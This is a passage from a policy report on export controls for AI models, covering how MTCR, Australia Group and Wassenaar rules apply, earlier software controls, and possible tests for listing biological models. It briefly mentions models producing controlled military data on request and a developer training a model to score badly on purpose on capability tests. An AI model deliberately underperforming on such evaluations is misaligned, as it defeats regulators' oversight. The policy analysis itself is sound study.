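| Unpublished model built to simulate a large missile | Fits MTCR entry 16.D.1 | Related technology may also need a licence | None | Licence required |

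**The closed chatbot.** The company wants to copy the weights to a data centre in another country. The model has many civilian uses, so it isn't specially designed for a weapon or any listed machine, and the company hasn't modified it for one. A government could try to treat the weights as technology, but it would have to name a listed item and show that the weights were required for it. The catch-all control would apply if the company knew the weights were going to a nuclear weapons laboratory. Letting a foreign customer use the chatbot online would not transfer the weights, and whether such access is itself an export is a separate question.

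**The open chatbot.** Publishing the model's weights makes no difference under the software and technology tests, which don't cover the model even when its weights are closed. If a regime later listed the model without changing its general rules, the public-domain exemption would still apply, so the new entry would cover closed weights but not identical published ones. Catch-all controls would rarely help, because a developer that uploads the weights for everyone has no particular recipient to suspect.

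Suppose a company trains a model on unpublished laboratory data to predict how mutations would affect a virus on the Australia Group's list. However dangerous the model is, it would not be controlled as software, because the Australia Group controls only software that is specifically listed. The one software entry on its biological equipment list concerns machines that synthesise DNA.

The technology test is more promising. The group's definition of technology includes information necessary for "development", which includes design. A model that predicts which changes make one listed virus spread more easily might well be directly associated with that virus. A model trained on thousands of mostly harmless viruses has a weaker connection to the listed one, even if its predictions about it are equally good. Using restricted data doesn't by itself make the model subject to control, but it makes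 it harder to argue that the weights merely repackage public information. The data might also need a separate licence if they show how to produce a listed pathogen.

A university that made the same model could claim the basic-research exemption. If either developer published the weights, the public-domain exemption would probably apply, even if the training data remained secret.

If a company trains a model to predict drag and heating on a rocket that just meets the MTCR's thresholds of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range, and the model has no other use, it clearly fits entry 16.D.1. A plan to use the model for launching satellites would not exempt it, because the rockets covered by the MTCR include space launch vehicles. Entry 16.E.1 covers technology for developing the model, which might include its training data or a detailed account of how the company trained it.

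If the company made the model general enough to predict airflow around airliners too, it could argue that the model was no longer specially designed for missiles. A chatbot retrained for missile simulation would raise the same problem, because 16.D.1 does not include the words "or modified". The entry refers to complete missiles that meet both the range and payload thresholds, so a simulator for a long-range missile with a much smaller payload might fall outside it, unless the software also modelled a listed subsystem such as a large rocket motor.

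### Why governments may disagree

Two careful governments could reach different decisions about the biological model. Brockmann finds that how the regimes' standards apply to AI is "open to interpretation", and that many states are unclear about how to apply them in national law. Some states also read "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others. The NSG's dual-use list and the Australia Group's biological equipment list use "specially designed" without defining it, which leaves even more to the judgment of national officials.

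Brockmann suggests that exporters look for signs of a model's purpose at each stage of its development. Raw data reveal little, but the data a company has selected and labelled often reflect what it wants the model to do. Many arms manufacturers prepare their own training data, which makes it easier to tell whether the resulting model is specially designed for a weapon. The method is much less useful for a chatbot trained on a large share of the internet. Brockmann acknowledges this limit and warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

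Brockmann recommends that states publish guidance on when a model meets the "required" and "specially designed or modified" tests. This would help companies and might make national decisions more consistent without a new list entry. But guidance can only explain the existing tests, and a general chatbot would not meet them under almost any reasonable reading.

### Can a model's answers be controlled?

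Some of a chatbot's answers might need an export licence even if its weights do not. The regimes define technology by the content of the information and do not require a human to have written it. Their definitions also include technical assistance, which covers instruction and consulting. A chatbot that helps an engineer fix a missile's guidance system does much the same work as a consultant.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US law already covers AI outputs that contain controlled technical information. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern military technical data, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern dual-use technology. Neither distinguishes between a missile schematic drawn by an engineer and one generated by a model.

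The article describes tests that Law Reform Institute researchers ran with an ITAR expert. They asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to trick them. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. But the researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. Some may have looked like controlled data without being accurate enough to make the equipment, so the tests are better evidence of a legal problem than of uplift.

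A Just Security article argues that when a user abroad gets such information from a closed model, the exporter should be the company that developed the system and provides access to it, since that company chooses the safeguards and decides who can use the model. US civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company might be liable even if the user had tricked the model. This is a plausible reading of the rules, but neither of the responsible US agencies had issued authoritative guidance on it when the article appeared.

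The public-domain exemption would protect a company whose model merely repeated a published manual. It is less likely to protect one whose model combined scattered facts into a new design, even if the model learned those facts from public text, because nobody had published that design before. A private reply to one user is not a publication either, even if anyone can use the chatbot. Under the ITAR, only certain channels of publication count, such as bookshops and public libraries, so some material on public websites may not qualify.

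These rules would be very hard to apply to every conversation. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality, which a user can lie about. The US rule on deemed exports treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a company could be in breach if a foreign employee gets a controlled answer from an unreleased model. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use, which include logging, staff screening and limits on access.

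Export controls on a model's answers would do little about open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can run it on a computer at home, and its answers then never cross a border.

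## Earlier controls on software: encryption, intrusion tools and DNA-synthesis software

Governments have used export-control regimes to control software that people can copy and download. Participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement restricted encryption programs in the 1990s and tools for breaking into computers in 2013, and the Australia Group listed a type of DNA-synthesis software in 2021. The limit on ordinary encryption products lasted a few years. The United States took almost eight years to put the control on intrusion tools into law, but less than one year to propose and adopt the DNA-synthesis control.

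### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an eavesdropper without it can try every possible key in turn. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. Governments could therefore write a simple number, the key length, into a control list, and an exporter could check it without guessing what a customer intended.

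The US government wanted to keep strong encryption from terrorists, drug smugglers and hostile states, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* of the Bureau of Export Administration, which then licensed dual-use exports. But COCOM, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, had exempted all public-domain and mass-market software under its General Software Note, according to Digital Data Security Limited, a seller of encryption software. Wassenaar kept the note, so companies could still export mass-market encryption programs with keys of any length.

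In December 1998 Wassenaar's 33 participants finished two years of work on new encryption rules. The main changes were:

- Products with keys of 56 bits or fewer no longer needed a licence. Until then, participants were supposed to control all encryption products, however weak.
- The General Software Note no longer applied to encryption. A new Cryptography Note exempted mass-market products only up to 64 bits, although it covered hardware as well as software.
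- The 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless every participant agreed to renew it.

*Cryptography and Liberty 1999* reports that the United States had led the push for tighter controls, with British support, and that Germany and the Scandinavian countries often led the opposition. The survey was published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group that campaigned against the controls. The United States also wanted easier export terms for products with key recovery, in which a third party keeps a copy of each user's key and gives it to the government on request. The other participants refused, a German official said in IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact*.

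The official added that publicly available software remained free of all restrictions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center found that the new controls also did not apply to intangible distribution, such as downloads. Canada and Germany indicated that they planned no strict new limits on mass-market software, and Switzerland said its liberal policy would not change.

By then anyone with an internet connection could send a strong encryption program abroad in seconds, and the center considered it nearly impossible to stop a program from spreading once it was released. Campaigners ran a website in Anguilla that invited people to break US export law by sending it a three-line encryption program. Some American companies moved their encryption work to countries with looser rules. The controls also faced a constitutional problem in the United States. CSIS notes that the Bernstein cases showed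 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech applies to source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

The United States put the Wassenaar changes into its own rules in January 2000 and went further by letting companies sell encryption products that officials had reviewed to non-government customers in most countries without an individual licence. Wassenaar's participants later removed the key-length limit for mass-market products, which in effect took those products off the list. The United States followed in June 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002).

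The 2002 rule also let people export publicly available encryption source code if they notified the agency or sent it a copy. Posting a mass-market encryption program on the internet, where anyone could download it, did not count as knowingly making a prohibited export. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would learn of each open-weight release but gain no power to stop it.

It is hard to tell how much the controls slowed the spread of encryption. In fiscal year 2000 the US agency approved 842 licence applications, worth about $1.9 billion, denied nine, worth about $3 million, and returned 243 without action. Denials made up only about 1% of its decisions, although the prospect of refusal may have deterred some exporters from applying.

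The Bureau of Export Administration maintained that the controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and valuable sales left a commercial trail. The agency was assessing its own work, and it acknowledged that open-source encryption was harder to control. One company told the agency that the control could not be enforced on internet sales because sellers had no way to verify who the buyer was.

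A 1996 executive order declared that encryption exports could harm national security even if buyers could apparently get comparable products abroad. It added that the government could not disclose the facts about foreign products without revealing classified information. A government could make the same claims about AI models, and outsiders would find them just as hard to check.

Encryption controls still apply to some specialised products but not to the ones that ordinary people use. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) note in *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* that the Wassenaar and EU lists include systems with a certain standard of encryption, so some spyware may need a licence.

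General chatbots, like mass-market encryption, have many legitimate users. But a competent programmer can write an encryption program from published mathematics, while recreating the weights of a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power. A control on closed weights might therefore work for longer than the encryption control did, at least until somebody published a comparable model.

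### Intrusion software

After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists and campaigners revealed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments in the Middle East and North Africa, which used them to violate human rights. In *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, Korzak (2025) names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the suppliers. The surveillance market had grown from almost nothing in 2001 to around $5 billion a year, according to an estimate quoted by Digitale Gesellschaft (2014), a German digital-rights group.

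Wassenaar's participants responded in December 2013 by adding two entries to their control list, one proposed by France and the other by the United Kingdom. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* sets out the wording of both. The French entry, 5.A.1.j, covers systems for monitoring internet traffic on a very large network, such as a national one. A product needs a licence only if it analyses, extracts and indexes the content of the traffic, and is specially designed to search for particular people and map their contacts. Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls, feared that this was too narrow to cover some of the worst systems.

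The British proposal concerned hacking tools. It defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. Entry 4.A.5 covers systems for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. A related control applied to the technology needed to develop intrusion software.

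This definition fits spyware, but it also fits many tools used for defence. Penetration testers simulate attacks on a client's network to find its weaknesses, and their tools may have to evade the same defences as spyware does. Privacy International warned shortly after the decision that the definitions were too broad and might cover more products than governments intended.

The EU added the new items to its control list in 2014, according to Bromley's *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology* (2017). The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in 2015, which companies and security researchers fiercely opposed. One objection was that researchers who found a flaw in a foreign company's software might have to wait for an export licence before they could warn the company, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United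 States*. Congress also objected, and the department abandoned the draft the same year.

In 2016 the United States proposed removing Wassenaar's control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary that the Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes. The State Department also brought in Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, to help renegotiate the text. She later said in Axios' *When governments turn spyware on citizens* (2018) that 20 years of experience had shown how hard it was to control software exports precisely.

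Participants amended the controls in 2016 and 2017. Notes added in 2017 exempt vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw so that it can be fixed) and the response to cyber incidents. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) points out that the notes do not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Some governments appear to use the entry to control the more advanced tools and exploits, because attackers can use them too.

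The United States adopted the amended controls in October 2021, seven years and ten months after Wassenaar's original decision. The US rules included a licence exception that lets companies send tools for legitimate cybersecurity work to most countries. For most of that period, European companies needed licences to export products that American companies could export without them, unless another control applied.

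### Effect on the spyware trade

Nobody seems to have measured the spyware trade in the same way before and after 2013, so there is no direct evidence of whether it shrank. The best available figures are Bromley and Maletta's compilation of the export licences that EU governments reported for the two types of product listed that year.

| EU export licences | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (applications) |
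|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for intrusion software | 7 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Internet surveillance systems | 10 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

EU governments granted 16 licences for intrusion-software systems in 2017 and refused 13. The control therefore blocked some European sales, although the customers may have bought similar products elsewhere. The licence figures show no clear trend, and those for 2022 come from only 14 member states. It is also unclear how many of the products were spyware, because some may have been penetration-testing tools.

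A control can also miss products that fall just outside its technical definition. In 2019, Wassenaar listed digital forensics tools, which extract data from phones and computers. EU governments reported only two licence applications for them across 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 EU companies appeared to supply such tools. Bromley and Maletta suggest that many of the products may not meet the technical thresholds in Wassenaar's entry.

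In August 2025 SIPRI's researchers found 43 companies making spyware in 18 countries. Israel had 11 of them, Italy nine and India five. The list was not exhaustive and probably undercounted companies in China and Russia, where public information is scarcer. There is no comparable count from 2013, but the trade had clearly survived the control.

Gaps in Wassenaar's membership explain only part of this. According to the study's figures, 25 of the 43 companies were in Wassenaar states, 16 were in non-member countries that use its list or the EU's, and the other two were in China, which neither belonged to Wassenaar nor used either list. But a country can copy the list and still apply it loosely. Korzak notes that Israel's controls on intrusion software are less strict than Wassenaar's, and that companies can move their offices to avoid licensing requirements.

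Governments can also approve sales that the control was meant to make them question. Bromley and Maletta cite a press report that the Greek government admitted licensing the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. Sales from one EU country to another do not need a licence under the 2013 entries. In 2023 a European Parliament inquiry found that some governments had used spyware against their critics and political opponents.

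The United States has also acted against individual companies. In November 2021 it put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to the companies named. The listing limits what they can buy from American suppliers and does not depend on an agreed definition of spyware. A government could take similar action against a company that sold AI tools for weapons work, but it would have to identify the company first.

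### Software for making DNA

The closest precedent for a control on AI tools in biology is the Australia Group's 2021 entry on software for nucleic acid synthesizers and assemblers. Synthesizers make strands of DNA or RNA from a sequence in a computer file, and assemblers join pieces into longer strands. The group already controlled some of these machines. With suitable software, someone could use them to make a pathogen or toxin without obtaining a sample or any controlled genetic material.

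The United States acted first, under a 2018 law that told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed export controls. The department asked the public for suggestions that November and received 36 comments on biotechnology, none of which specifically addressed DNA-synthesis software. It still proposed a control on the software on 6 November 2020, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2020). The control would have applied only in the United States unless the Australia Group adopted something similar, and the 2018 law required the government to propose it to the relevant regime.

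The group considered the entry at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and later adopted it through its silence procedure. Participants provisionally accept a measure at a meeting, and it becomes a group decision if none objects by a set date. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg dates the decision to August 2021. The US rule appeared in the Federal Register (2021) on 5 October and took effect the same day, eleven months after the American proposal.

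The new US entry, 2D352, covers software that is designed for one of the listed assemblers or synthesizers and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". A functional genetic element is a piece of genetic material that does something in a cell, such as a gene.

A program that only monitored the machine's temperature would fail the second condition. An AI model that designed genes on an ordinary computer and saved them as text files would probably fail the first, however dangerous its designs were, because its developer had not designed it for a listed machine. If a manufacturer built the same model into a synthesizer's operating software, the package could meet both conditions. The United States also controls technology for developing software covered by 2D352. That technology might include unpublished information about how the manufacturer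 trained such a model.

Only four respondents commented on the American proposal. One objected to the words "capable of", because an exporter might not know that its software could do something it was never designed to do. The department replied that controlling only software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow. This exchange is relevant to AI because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

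Another respondent supported the control because benchtop synthesizers may include screening software that blocks dangerous sequences, and someone who obtained the software easily might learn how to get around the screening. A third worried about trade and joint research with allies. The department answered that exports to other Australia Group members would generally not need a licence.

The department expected about 15 licence applications a year and put the total cost of the extra paperwork at $230. Some applications would concern deemed exports, since many American universities used the software and employed or taught foreign nationals. Sidley's *New BIS Controls Added for Biotech Software Could Trigger CFIUS Filing* (2021) warned that the listing could also force some companies to notify the US committee that reviews foreign investments.

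There seem to be no public figures on US licences granted or refused under the entry, or on prosecutions. Published US export reports give details only for the largest categories of goods. A law passed in August 2025 requires a fuller annual report to Congress, but the public will see only aggregate statistics. The entry shows that a regime can agree on a control for biological software, but there is no evidence yet that the control has kept the software from anyone.

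### Why the three controls fared differently

| | Mass-market encryption | Intrusion software | DNA-synthesis software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime's decision | December 1998 | December 2013 | 2021, after a meeting in May |
| US rule | January 2000 | October 2021 | October 2021 |
| Main test | Length of the key | What the software does to a device | Designed for a listed machine and able to design and build genetic elements |
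| Published code | Exempt under Wassenaar; US exporters had to notify the government | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |
| Evidence of effect | About 1% of US decisions on all encryption exports in fiscal 2000 were denials | 13 EU refusals in 2017; 43 known spyware makers in 2025 | No public data |

The success of a software control seems to depend more on how many legitimate users it affects than on how precisely it is worded. Key length was an exact test, but the mass-market limit still failed, partly because businesses needed strong encryption to trade online. The phrase "capable of" in the DNA entry is broad, but it caused little trouble because the entry applies only to software for a few specialised machines. The intrusion entry was broad and affected thousands of people who needed to share their work quickly across borders.

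An AI control defined by a general ability, such as helping to design a virus, could draw the same objections from vaccine researchers that the control on intrusion software drew from security researchers. A control tied to particular laboratory machines would be easier to accept, but it would miss most of the AI models that worry governments.

The timing of consultation probably mattered too. The United States asked for public comments on the DNA software before the Australia Group adopted the entry, when it could still have changed the wording fairly easily. It published its draft rule on intrusion software more than a year after the Wassenaar participants had agreed on the text. When researchers found serious problems, the United States had to persuade all the other participants to reopen the agreement. Governments that want to list AI models would be wise to show their draft to developers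 and scientists before taking it to a regime.

But consultation would not have solved every problem. The DNA proposal drew so few comments that it might have passed just as easily without them. If participants had consulted security researchers about the intrusion entry in 2013, the researchers would have objected, and the participants might then have failed to agree on any text.

None of the three controls did much to restrict published code. This mattered less for the control on DNA-synthesis software, because the software is of little use without a suitable machine, which is also controlled. An open-weight model needs only ordinary computing equipment to produce a design, so controls on laboratory equipment and DNA sales may achieve more than a control on the model.

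### The case for controls that cannot stop copying

Supporters of software controls argue that a control can be useful even if determined buyers evade it. Bromley and Maletta credit the spyware entries with helping governments agree on which tools are most dangerous and define them in technical terms. Companies that apply for licences must also tell the government what they are selling, to whom and for what use. Officials can then refuse a sale, limit how the buyer uses the product, or prosecute a company that exports without permission.

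There is some evidence that the entries helped to establish a norm. Since 2012 Wassenaar has added five categories of surveillance tool to its list, and at least 22 countries that belong to neither Wassenaar nor the EU, or to only one of them, apply the Wassenaar or EU list. By 2025, 43 states, home to 68% of the companies that make surveillance tools, had committed to using export controls to prevent transfers of such tools that might enable human rights abuses. Access Now, a digital-rights group, saw the 2013 entries as part of a longer history of national controls on similar technologies, so the norm is not due to Wassenaar alone. Later scandals, such as the use of Pegasus spyware against journalists and politicians, probably did at least as much to change governments' views.

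The records can also help people outside government. The United Kingdom and Switzerland publish enough detail for the public to identify licences for spyware, and journalists have obtained more through freedom-of-information requests. Most countries publish much less. If developers of the most capable biological AI models had to apply for licences, even confidential records would give governments a better idea of which foreign institutions were seeking those models.

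The argument about prosecutions is plausible but harder to support with evidence. Without a licensing requirement, a company that sells a dangerous tool to an abusive government may break no export law. If a control list clearly covers the tool, prosecutors have an offence to charge, and they do not have to prove that nobody else could have supplied the tool. But they still have to discover the sale. Bromley and Maletta note that enforcing controls on electronic transfers takes skills such as digital forensics, which smaller states may lack.

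These benefits would be greatest for AI models with closed weights. The developer is usually a known company with staff, records and assets, and a strong commercial reason to keep the weights from spreading. If it needed a licence to send them abroad, officials could examine the recipient and punish the company if it ignored the rules. If a developer published its weights, the government would gain no record of recipients and no offence to prosecute unless the regimes changed the public-domain exemption.

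## What a control-list entry for AI models could say

General AI models fall outside nearly all the existing entries, so a regime's members would have to write a new one to control them. The entry would need a criterion that a company can apply before exporting a model and an official can check afterwards. Governments could base that criterion on the computing power used in training, the type of training data, the model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, or its declared purpose. The United States has written two national entries for AI, one for model weights and one for software that analyses satellite images. No regime appears to have adopted either.

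### The US control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Later retraining counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. The agency classed weights as technology, although the same document describes AI models as software programs.

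The agency called training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, a "reasonable proxy" for the model's performance. Developers set a compute budget before training, so a company would know early whether its model would need a licence. The agency chose 10²⁶ operations as the threshold because models below that level were already stored all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The agency acknowledged that better measures than compute might appear.

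The licence requirement applied to every destination. Officials would normally approve exports to 18 partners, including Japan and Germany, and refuse them elsewhere. Exporters could send weights without a licence to companies based in those countries, including most of their foreign branches, if the recipient took certain security measures. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on chips made with US technology. It placed no new limits on using a model online.

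The agency exempted open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open publication, such as independent safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. The agency reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a weaker model if they could download a better one.

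This second exemption meant that a developer in any country, including China, could raise the American threshold by publishing a stronger model. Suppose matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even if it was much better than the open model at designing viruses, because the comparison used general benchmarks.

Companies could also retrain an open model without bringing it under export control, up to a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. In the same example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining an open model on virus data with 10²³ operations would use less than 1/700 of that.

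Entry 4E091 was poorly suited to biological design tools. The agency's own example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, but the entry would have covered such a model only if training it took as much compute as training a leading chatbot.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But a year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce formally repealed it only in late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an article in an investment newsletter. No company ever had to comply with 4E091, so there is no record of how well its test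 would have worked.

Since then the agency has concentrated on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips and extended them to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop buyers from getting round the restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

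The Commerce Department has also controlled models by name, in a 2026 letter that required a licence for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. An essay from the Harvard Law Review points out that the department could, in principle, have put them on the control list instead. The department later relaxed the restriction, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A list of names makes clear which models need a licence, but officials would have to add each new version and each competitor's equivalent. That might work for one government dealing with a few companies, but it would suit a regime badly because participants usually take months or years to change a list.

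### The US control on satellite-image software

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) used a much narrower test. From 6 January 2020, exporters needed a licence to send this software anywhere except Canada. The entry, 0D521, covered programs specially designed to train one type of neural network, a deep convolutional network, to analyse images of the Earth's surface. A program needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

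- It had a graphical interface in which the user could pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples.
- It adjusted the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network to detect the chosen object.
- It then used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

An engineer could check for these features in an afternoon, but a developer could avoid the control almost as easily. A program that took typed commands instead of using a graphical interface would not meet the first condition. A program that trained another type of neural network would also fall outside the entry, however useful it was for finding military targets.

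The control was temporary and lasted one year, but the agency could extend the control twice if the United States had proposed one to the relevant regime. The United States did so at Wassenaar during the first year. But Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The agency therefore extended the control until 6 January 2023.

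The control appears to have lapsed on that date. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the entry, with the same end date and no extension. The table also lists an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016, so a listed item is not necessarily still controlled. The pandemic explains the first two years of delay at Wassenaar but not why the participants failed to adopt the entry in 2022.

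### Four possible tests

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest general models | Small specialised models and retrained open models | Within a few years |
| Type of training data | Specialised biological models | Chatbots with a small share of biological data | Slowly |
| Measured capability | Capable models of any size | Abilities that the test leaves out or the developer hides | Possibly within months |
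| Declared purpose | Tools openly built for a listed item | General models and falsely described tools | Very slowly |

**Training compute** is easy for a developer to calculate. A common estimate for a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. If a model has 500 billion weights and its developer trains it on 30 trillion fragments, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold. With 35 trillion fragments, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over it. Both versions would fill a file of about one terabyte at two bytes per weight, so a customs officer would need the developer's training records to tell which one needed a licence.

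A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide to a model's capabilities as training methods improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same performance, then in three years they could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁵. A regime could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more models that pose no unusual danger.

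The **type of training data** is a better guide to what a specialised model is for. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 combined this test with compute. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This was a reporting requirement, not an export control, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is still a useful precedent because it accounted for the possibility that a biological model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the training compute of a chatbot.

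Developers could evade a limit on the share of biological data in a model's training set by adding other data. If a training set has 600 billion units of biological data and 400 billion of ordinary text, 60% of it is biological. Adding another 300 billion units of text lowers the share to 46%, below a 50% limit, without removing any biological data. A limit on the total amount of biological data would prevent this, but it would also cover general chatbots trained on a lot of biology. Neither the training data nor the compute used leaves a simple mark in the weights that a customs officer could check.

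A test of **measured capability** comes closest to what governments worry about, and it could cover a small model that a compute threshold would miss. But a high score does not prove uplift, as the laboratory trial with novices showed. The result also depends on how well the testers use the model, whether they switch off its safety filters, and whether its developer has trained it to do badly on purpose. If the questions leak, a later model may have memorised the answers.

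Chance would also affect which models need a licence. Suppose a model needs one if it answers 70% of questions correctly, and its true ability is 68%. On a test of 100 questions, it would reach 70% more than a third of the time. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would do so about one time in eleven. A regime would therefore need a long test, and would have to replace the questions regularly. It might also have to raise the threshold as ordinary models improved, or nearly every new model would need a licence.

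**Declared purpose** is the basis of many existing entries, including those for software "specially designed" for a listed item. Exporters and officials know how to apply it, and it doesn't depend on a number that will soon be out of date. *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025), by a government-relations strategist, proposes sorting models into tiers by risk level and intended use. Models built for the military or surveillance might face strict limits, while those for medicine or climate science would move more freely. Academic projects and open-source development would be exempt under defined safeguards.

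This would be reasonable for many AI products but risky in biology. A company may honestly describe its model as a tool for designing vaccines, yet the same model may predict how a virus could evade them. The purpose can also change after export if the recipient retrains the model.

### An illustrative entry for biological models

Since each test has a different weakness, an entry could combine several of them. The following wording is only an illustration, and an Australia Group entry would need more careful definitions:

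A control-list entry could cover the weights of any AI model that meets all three of the following conditions. First, DNA, RNA or protein sequences, or laboratory measurements of them, make up at least 50% of the training data. Second, training took at least 10²³ operations, including the training of any earlier model on which the developer built. Third, on a test held by participating governments, the model picks the more dangerous of two variants of a listed virus in at least 70% of pairs. The entry would exempt published weights.

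Someone guessing at random would score 50% on the test in the third condition. Applying the entry to four hypothetical models gives these results:

| Model | Biological data | Operations | Score | Licence? | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: virus design tool | 95% | 4 × 10²³ | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| B: outbreak-tracking model | 90% | 2 × 10²³ | 78% | Yes | No, wrongly caught |
| C: small virus design tool | 100% | 6 × 10²² | 84% | No | No, wrongly missed |
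| D: general chatbot | 2% | 5 × 10²⁶ | 80% | No | No, wrongly missed |

The entry works as intended for Model A unless the developer publishes the weights. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help with published models, but only at certain chokepoints.

Model B has memorised published results about variants that have already appeared in outbreaks, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. It offers almost no help with weapons development, but its developer would need a licence to share it with a foreign health agency. Governments could avoid this mistake by testing models only on unpublished variants. But somebody would first have to measure how dangerous those variants are, and that research could be hazardous.

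Model C is better than Model A at the task that matters, but it falls below the compute limit because its developer trained it more efficiently. Lowering the limit to 5 × 10²² operations would cover it, at least until someone trained a version with less compute. Governments could also drop the compute condition. Every developer of a biological model would then have to put it through the government's test before exporting it, including university groups whose models are far too weak to pass. The compute condition is useful mainly because it spares these groups from testing.

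Even 10²³ operations is not much computation. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 70,000 hours, so a company with 1,000 such chips could finish in three days. It would take the same company nearly eight years to reach the American entry's 10²⁶ operations.

Model D falls outside the entry because biology makes up only 2% of its training data. But if its developer spread the compute evenly over the data, 10²⁵ operations went into biology, 25 times as many as in Model A's whole training. Removing the data condition would extend the entry to Model D and most of the other leading chatbots. The entry would then affect millions of people who have nothing to do with biology, and it would probably meet the same kind of opposition as the controls on encryption and intrusion software. A separate entry for general models would describe its target more accurately,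 but it would be no easier to agree on.

An exporter could check the first two conditions from its own records. The third would need a government laboratory, or a trusted outside one, to run the test without revealing the questions. Hoefer suggests "shared assurance labs" among allied countries, which could do this. In practice, a customs officer would check whether the exporter had a certificate from the laboratory, since the officer could learn very little from the file itself.

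### Published proposals

SIPRI suggests that Wassenaar or the EU add entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition. These entries could include technical parameters that make it easier to classify training data and models. SIPRI also wants governments to say more clearly which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as use in fully autonomous weapons, and to extend their military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and buyers.

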